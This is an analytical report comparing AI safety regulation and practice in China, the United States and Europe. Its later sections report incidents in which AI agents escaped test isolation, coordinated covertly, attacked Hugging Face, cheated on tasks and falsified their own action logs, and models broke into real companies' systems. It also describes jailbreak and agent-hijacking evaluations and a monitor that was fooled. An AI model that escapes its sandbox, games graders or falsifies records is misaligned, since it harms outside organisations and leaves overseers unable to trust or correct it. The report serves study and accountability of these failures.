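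The CAC has also proposed a mandatory safety standard for agents. The draft covers activity logs, emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Some people involved object that "agent" has no clear definition and that binding rules now could hold back innovation. The Standardization Administration of China has scheduled the standard for drafting in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划* (2026).

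Even if strict, that standard would apply to agent applications on phones, computers and cloud services, and the 2025 standard covers services for the public. Neither would clearly cover a powerful model that a company was still testing in its own laboratory, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. California's law covers some internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it poses.

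China has no general AI law to fill the gap. A senior official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Three groups of legal scholars have written model laws, but these are only suggestions.

Rules for open-weight models are at an equally early stage. TC260 has begun drafting rules on how developers release such models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes legal scholars' proposals for these rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let developers release basic models after filing, require a security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and keep the models most important to national security closed or nearly closed. Huang Li would ban the release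 of any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon.

Few American politicians have gone as far as Huang, and China may adopt stricter rules on open weights than the United States. But at the end of 2026, these were still proposals. American and European developers already had legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, while Chinese developers had mostly guidance, at least within China.

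Chinese companies may have stricter duties abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. That is below California's threshold but about twice the European one, so a Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe should have the same duties as an American competitor. The Act exempts makers of free open-weight models from some of the paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. A law can therefore bind foreign companies that want to do business where it applies, but it can't do much about weights that people have already downloaded from elsewhere.

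### The state's power to direct a company

The Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights, by law or other means. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed it. He doubts that they fear dissidents will use such models, because people in China must verify their identities to get online, the state watches the big platforms, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a rise in cyber threats to China is more likely to change their minds.

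Officials have started to use this power more openly. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that the reported limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. The government had already forced the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta had agreed to the deal in December 2025, and China's planning agency led the security review.

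On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters would need a license for the weights and core technology of a large model if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, use or training efficiency.

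According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model met the first test in October, but four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The ranking test is vague enough to cover much smaller models. The draft would also ban all exports of some technologies, including AI that writes malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

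The rules may restrict open-weight models less than the tests suggest. Technology that a company has already made public is exempt, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes. The ministry has also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licenses, for exports involving open-source AI. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models quickly, before the rules become final. The rules were still a proposal on December 3, but since October companies had been required to register certain transfers, such as sales of covered technology to foreign buyers.

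The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks by "non-state actors" and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Those aims may be sincere, but the rules would also protect valuable technology from foreign rivals, and a license to export a model doesn't require its developer to make it safer for users in China. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* describes a likely business model in which companies keep their technology at home and sell access to it abroad.

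The American government can also intervene forcefully, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. But it had no settled test for when to allow a release. About two weeks later, officials were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), which blamed infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry over how to measure AI risk.

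Washington has less power over published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights. If the Commerce Ministry adopts its draft, Beijing will have clearer legal power over weight exports than Washington has.

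The European Commission's powers are narrower but better defined. Under the AI Act it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which it can challenge in court.

### Where Chinese developers are less regulated

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model may say | Detailed rules on political and other content, with filing for public services | No comparable rules; some conditions on federal purchases | No political test for models |
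| Catastrophic risk | Mostly guidance; mandatory agent standard in preparation | Binding in California; New York follows in January 2027; federal testing mostly voluntary | Binding duties since August 2025 |
| Power to direct a company | Very broad; export licensing proposed in October 2026 | Considerable, but with few settled rules and no known tool for published weights | Limited to powers set out in law |
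| Enforcement | Review through filing; doubtful for the stricter data rules | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines possible since August 2026 |

Chinese AI companies must check their training data for political content and may soon need a license to send a model abroad, so "less regulated" is a poor general description of them. It is defensible for catastrophic risk, where California and the European Union have enforceable duties and China mostly has recommendations. But this difference is smaller than it sounds, because California's duties consist largely of writing plans and reports, European regulators have been able to issue fines for only a few months, and Congress could cancel the state laws with a single act.

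The Chinese government's power to direct companies could help or harm safety. If Beijing decided that open-weight models were too dangerous, it could probably stop their release within weeks and without much public argument. It could just as easily order a company to build a system for the police or the army. This makes Chinese developers easier to regulate, if regulation means only that a government can make companies obey. But public control also requires that the public can influence the government giving the orders.

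### Few firms and few decision-makers

An American developer has to obey American law, but the law leaves most of the important decisions to the developer, such as which abilities to build, how quickly, and who gets the strongest version. OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, though its proposal would still leave the final decision about each release to the developer.

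Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this objection to Amodei. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes his own warnings, but doesn't think even a sincere executive should have so much power. He argues that every proposal in Amodei's plan to slow AI development benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise the proposals when they got in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

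Karpf's best argument concerns the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit to its offices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He predicts that evaluators paid much less than Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid just as well would depend on money from the same investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

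Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the laws Amodei asked for in June would bind Anthropic too. But Congress had passed none of them when Karpf wrote, and until it passes such laws, the evaluators depend on Anthropic's consent.

Companies influence the rules in both China and France. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft China's 2025 safety standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in 2023, it turned against strict rules for them. Kraus connects this reversal with the rise of Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act could kill the company.

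Kraus saw that reversal as part of a wider retreat. In 2025, leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, issued a statement on AI that omitted the word "safety". The British and American testing institutes both dropped the word from their names, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. The retreat was not complete, since California adopted SB 53 weeks after Kraus wrote this in August 2025. But it shows that a democracy may relax its rules as AI grows more powerful, partly because its leaders want to win the race to develop it.

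A democratic government may also use AI against its own people. The Decoder reports that Amodei has called mass surveillance and mass propaganda against citizens entirely illegitimate. He accepts that the Fourth Amendment already makes mass surveillance illegal in the United States, but he wants new legislation or even a constitutional amendment because AI may create situations that existing law does not cover. He also worries that AI weapons could let a handful of people command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

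Anthropic's business complicates Amodei's position. The company supplies Claude to classified government networks through partners including Palantir, a data company whose software US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to find migrants. The Decoder sees no fundamental conflict between this business and Amodei's limits, but it suggests that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home while he tries to defend democracy from autocrats abroad.

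### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over who sets the limits on military AI. Their contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

Amodei refused in a statement on February 26. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with information about Americans that the government can legally buy. He said officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. He called these threats contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated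 Claude as essential to it.

The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

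Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under another law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. These rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies until the courts made a final decision about whether the government had acted lawfully.

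Both the Pentagon and Anthropic could claim to be defending democratic control. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected. If every supplier could decide which lawful orders to support, a few executives would be setting military policy. On the other hand, Anthropic was refusing to sell a particular service, which companies may normally do, and the government went well beyond finding another supplier by trying to damage Anthropic's business with other customers.

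A law on military AI would have been a more democratic answer than either side's. Congress could have decided how far the armed forces may use autonomous weapons and whether agencies may use AI to analyze data they buy about citizens. Because it had not, officials and a single company, Anthropic, fought over those questions in a contract negotiation. The dispute also shows that a careful developer in a democracy can lose its place to a competitor, since OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours.

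### Courts, elections and open criticism

Supporters of the democratic case can reply that the dispute is evidence for their side. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the military, sued the government and won a preliminary ruling 17 days later. A Chinese company that refused similar work could not count on a court to protect it, because the Communist Party leads China's courts. A developer in a democracy may still lose, but the government has to give its reasons to an independent judge.

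People outside the companies can also challenge those in power. Karpf can argue under his own name that Amodei should have less power. Reporters can describe confusion in the White House, and state legislators can pass a safety law that the president opposes. Voters can remove officials who make bad decisions, though usually only after those decisions have had some effect.

Chinese scholars also openly disagree about open weights, and companies tell regulators which parts of the export rules they find unclear. The Party allows such debate about how to govern AI, but it does not allow public campaigns to replace those in charge. Its rules also require AI services to help suppress that kind of criticism.

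Chinese authorities use AI directly for the same purpose. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on model tests, procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. It describes how the Party uses AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. It also finds that the Party has created markets that reward private companies for better censorship tools. In China, strong state control of AI companies means weaker public control of the state, so counting laws can't settle whether the third premise is true.

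The reply works better for abuse of power than for accidents. A court can stop an unlawful order, and an election can replace a government that spies on its citizens, as long as the government has not used AI to make itself impossible to remove. Neither can recover control of an AI system that has escaped, or recall published weights. Controls against those dangers have to come before release, and sometimes before training, and American law still leaves nearly all of them to the developer.

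Democratic institutions also move more slowly than the technology. Congressional elections come every two years, while American developers' lead over Chinese ones is about six or seven months. A voter who dislikes how a company used that lead may not get to object at the polls until after Chinese developers have caught up.

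## Whether American developers behave more safely than Chinese ones

American and Chinese law both leave developers much freedom before they release a model, so the third premise also depends on how carefully companies use that freedom. Outsiders can partly check Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. They can test finished models, read what developers publish and examine what has gone wrong.

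### Safety tests of Chinese models

To support its view that Chinese developers take less care, Anthropic cites a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

In one test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

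Another test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Unlike jailbreaks, which mostly help malicious users, hijacking harms honest ones, so this weakness matters even to a company that trusts all its staff.

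In July 2026, CAISI tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help with hacking, and the results were mixed. The researchers wrote 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. They also tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without the jailbreak, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks the researchers gave it, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning a victim. An attacker who left out the motive would therefore not need a jailbreak.

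The nonprofit SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded the answers for detail, not accuracy, so the results don't show that the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A compliance rate such as DeepSeek's 94% is therefore a poor measure of how much a model would help an attacker.

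GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. CAISI had changed its tests since 2025, so the two sets of results don't measure progress exactly, but they show that not all Chinese models have the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's.

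Moonshot's models have a weaker record. According to Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models. Anthropic's summary gives no figures, but it is consistent with CAISI's finding that other Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions even more often than GLM-5.2. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the later Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent" attempts at exploitation.

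### Whether the tests compare like with like

In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and the Opus models as ordinary customers get them, including any filters around the model. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as bare weights on its own servers. When an American model blocked a request, the block may have come from an outside filter, which the Chinese models lacked. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, and it warned that hosted versions might give different results. The 2025 evaluation had the same imbalance. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself.

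This comparison is reasonable for judging what a criminal can get, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 without filters but can't download Opus at all. The comparison may even make the Chinese models look too safe, because CAISI left their trained refusals in place. Users can remove these by changing the model's weights, a technique called abliteration.

This comparison is a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model, because the American results also reflect the companies' filters. CAISI could have made it fairer by sending the same malicious requests to the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used in its capability tests, which had their outer safeguards switched off. Still, a company that publishes its weights knows that users can run them without filters, so its disadvantage in this comparison is partly its own choice.

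An American open-weight model would be a better comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the 2025 evaluation, but NIST's announcement gives only a combined figure for them. Ticong reports that the American models complied in 5% to 12% of cases. If gpt-oss was included in the jailbreak test, an open-weight model refused at least 88% of the requests, and openness alone can't explain why R1-0528 answered 94%. That would still be evidence from only one company's model. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards included no American open-weight model, and Amazon did not release Ergo until December 2026.

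Differences between companies also make it harder to compare countries. Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both closed American models. Judging American developers by Opus 4.7 would lead to a very different conclusion than judging them by Grok 4.5.

CAISI is also an American agency judging foreign rivals. President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly. But CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results along with the bad ones, and anyone can download the model's weights and run similar tests. SaferAI's findings match CAISI's on exploits and biology, and Britain's AISI worked on the assessment of Kimi K3. Politics probably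 affects which models CAISI examines, and how officials describe the results, more than the scores.

Refusing more requests isn't always safer. Two American models, Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its platform. The company's logs contained real attack commands, and Anthropic's safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. CAISI's 30 hacking requests avoid this problem because each has a plainly bad purpose. The ExploitBench tasks are more ambiguous, since defenders also write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.2 attempts these tasks, which is a real risk, but a model that refused them all would also turn away people with good reasons to ask.

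### What developers publish and promise

Tests of finished models don't reveal much about how a company makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess this. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence up to June 3, 2026, on nine companies. The experts graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The highest possible score is 4.3.

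| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | Yes |
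| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, nearly twice the difference between the national averages, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. On these scores, which American company leads could matter more than whether the leader is American or Chinese.

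The national difference almost disappears in the grades for current harms, which cover safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and reported incidents. Converted to numbers, these grades average about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones. The American companies may do worse here than in other categories partly because their failures attract more attention from reporters and courts. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google down over lawsuits about users' suicides, and xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children.

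Most of the overall gap therefore comes from areas that depend heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it can't verify companies' statements. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies rely less on published promises of their own.

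Even so, the Chinese companies publish little about severe risks. None of the three has a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They got slight credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". By Anthropic's count, 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

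Z.ai does more on safety than its Chinese peers. It has built some safety research into its products and has some plans for responding to incidents. Reviewers credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But on the most serious dangers, both companies largely follow government guidance, an approach the institute calls "complete passivity". China's rules on catastrophic risk are still mostly recommendations, so a company that waits for instructions may do very little.

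American companies have made more detailed safety promises than Chinese ones, but they have been loosening them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

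These conditions weaken the case for building first. Its supporters want careful companies to lead because careless rivals are close behind, but the revised frameworks treat a careless rival as a reason for a careful company to relax its own safeguards. American developers' care therefore depends partly on their competitors, and may be least reliable in the close race that supporters fear.

The grades are worst for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The three leaders do more research on controlling such systems than their Chinese rivals, which supports a modest version of the third premise, but the grades don't support the idea that any of the three knows how to control these systems.

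### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned down. OpenAI wanted each agent, a separate running copy of a model, to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages and reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An internal research model was responsible for most of this behavior.

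METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated grader would check their methods, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents went ahead even though they had reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorized.

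The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Developers rely on these records to find out what a model has done, so falsifying them could make later incidents harder to detect.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. A team noticed the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Staff rebuilt the package store and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new board. A security alert exposed the activity on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed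 some training and promised tighter isolation.

METR's investigation was more independent than a company's own report could be, but OpenAI set its limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded most of the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR reported that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR said its editing was partly influenced by worry that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not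 disclosed some matters.

### Incidents at Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. All four happened in environments built by Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

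The models behaved quite differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it realized that they were real.
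- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

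Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given it access. A Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

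### Why incident counts can't rank the two countries

The incidents are strong evidence against holding the third premise confidently. In the same month that Amodei wrote that American companies were carefully preventing alignment risks, Anthropic reported that it had failed to anticipate one. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment shortly before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Its reviewers also warned that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's models only after the company had used them widely internally. Good published procedures evidently didn't guarantee that OpenAI could contain an unreleased model.

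The published incidents are much weaker evidence that Chinese developers are safer. An incident becomes public only if people notice and disclose it. Suppose that American developers have 10 escapes and publish 6, while Chinese developers have 15 and publish 1. The public record would show fewer Chinese incidents even though Chinese developers had more. It would look the same if Chinese developers had had only one escape and published it.

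Escapes can easily go unnoticed. Anthropic knew of no incidents of this kind until it searched for them in July, and neither of the two affected organizations it initially reached had detected the intrusions. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its target was simulated. A developer that searches badly or not at all could therefore have a clean record for years despite escapes.

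The counts also depend on how capable the models are and how developers test them. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a company, and the best American models were several months ahead. Developers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, which gives it a chance to escape. A Chinese developer that ran fewer such tests might have fewer escapes, but it would know less about its models.

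Chinese developers have made few comparable disclosures. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. The American disclosures were much more detailed and deserve some credit, even though OpenAI's was not entirely unprompted. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that nobody else had reported, published a transcript of the Mythos 5 case and signed an agreement for METR to investigate.

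Researchers could compare the two countries' models more directly by putting them through the same exercise. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so outsiders could run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro through a similar simulation without permission from Z.ai or Moonshot. They would have to allow for differences in hacking skill, because a model that fails to break in may simply be less skilled.

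## What releasing a model's weights changes

Because Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.3, researchers can test the model without asking Z.ai, and a criminal can use it without Z.ai finding out.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces the risks of open-weight models mainly to the developer's loss of control over who uses them and how. Most of a closed model's safeguards depend on that control.

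| Safeguard | Closed model | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer can strengthen them at any time | Stay in the published files, but users can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Can cover every user | Work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Monitoring | Developer can watch for misuse | Developer sees nothing by default; a host may watch its own customers |
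| Bans | Developer can shut a user out | A host can too, but the user can go elsewhere |
| Repairs | Reach everyone at once | Reach only people who switch to the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends all access | Ends only the developer's own downloads |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Largely survives, unless someone supplies the material |

Criminals can also misuse some of a closed model's abilities. Jailbreaks get past filters, and some developers let customers fine-tune a model remotely, which can weaken its refusals. But a closed model's developer can respond when it discovers the problem.

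### Why nobody can undo a release

Each downloaded copy is a complete, working model. It runs without contacting the developer, and its owner can pass it on. In early 2023, Meta tried to limit its first Llama model to approved researchers, but the weights soon spread to people it had not approved.

Ordinary software has the same problem. ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models to carry out cyberattacks, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. Its developer said it was only for authorized security testing, and removed it in October after attackers used it. A month later the FBI warned that copies, adapted versions and a paid edition were still circulating (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

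The largest models are harder to pass around than a hacking program, and few criminals own the hardware to run them. If the main cloud hosts all stopped offering such a model, many people would lose practical access to it. But a government or well-funded gang that had kept a copy could still use it, so cooperation among hosts can reduce the number of users but can't reverse the release.

### What users gain

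Honest users also benefit from the developer's lack of control over released weights. A hospital can run and fine-tune an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to another company. A hospital that rents the model from a host loses some of this privacy, because its data goes to the host.

Users with suitable hardware pay only for the computing they use. Others can choose among competing hosts, which tends to keep prices down. Researchers have also adapted open models to languages that the original developers served poorly.

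Independence from a single supplier matters most when that supplier changes its plans. Companies that relied on Fable 5 lost it when the US government made Anthropic withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company keeps on its own machines, and AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open weights. Stability also helps scientists, who can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it.

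Safety researchers often need a model's weights. AISI's Model Transparency team does some of its work on open models because it needs to look inside the models it studies. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defenses, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Other scientists have harmless reasons for wanting a model without filters. One group simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have suppressed.

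Researchers can't answer every question with the weights alone. To find out whether a model learned a bias from its training data, for example, they need the data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

Open weights also spread power, because users can set their own limits on what a model may be asked. With a closed model, the developer alone sets those limits for millions of people. Kapoor and colleagues add that heavy dependence on a few models could make many services fail in the same way at once. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used computer chips that exposed much of the world's computing to attack.

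Releasing weights does little to reduce concentration elsewhere in the industry. A company that fine-tunes a free model still depends on a few chipmakers, and on a richer developer to build the next model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most users of open weights could not have built the frontier models they can modify.

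### What attackers did in 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed programs like ARTEX, which attackers combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The resellers provide unauthorized access to models through developers' services, so open weights are only part of the NCSC's explanation.

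ARTEX is a harness, software that gives an AI model tools, a record of what it has found and a way to divide work among several agents. It contains no model of its own, but attackers can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. On the attackers' systems described in the FBI's alert, Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, low price and lack of visible guardrails, according to the alert's text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

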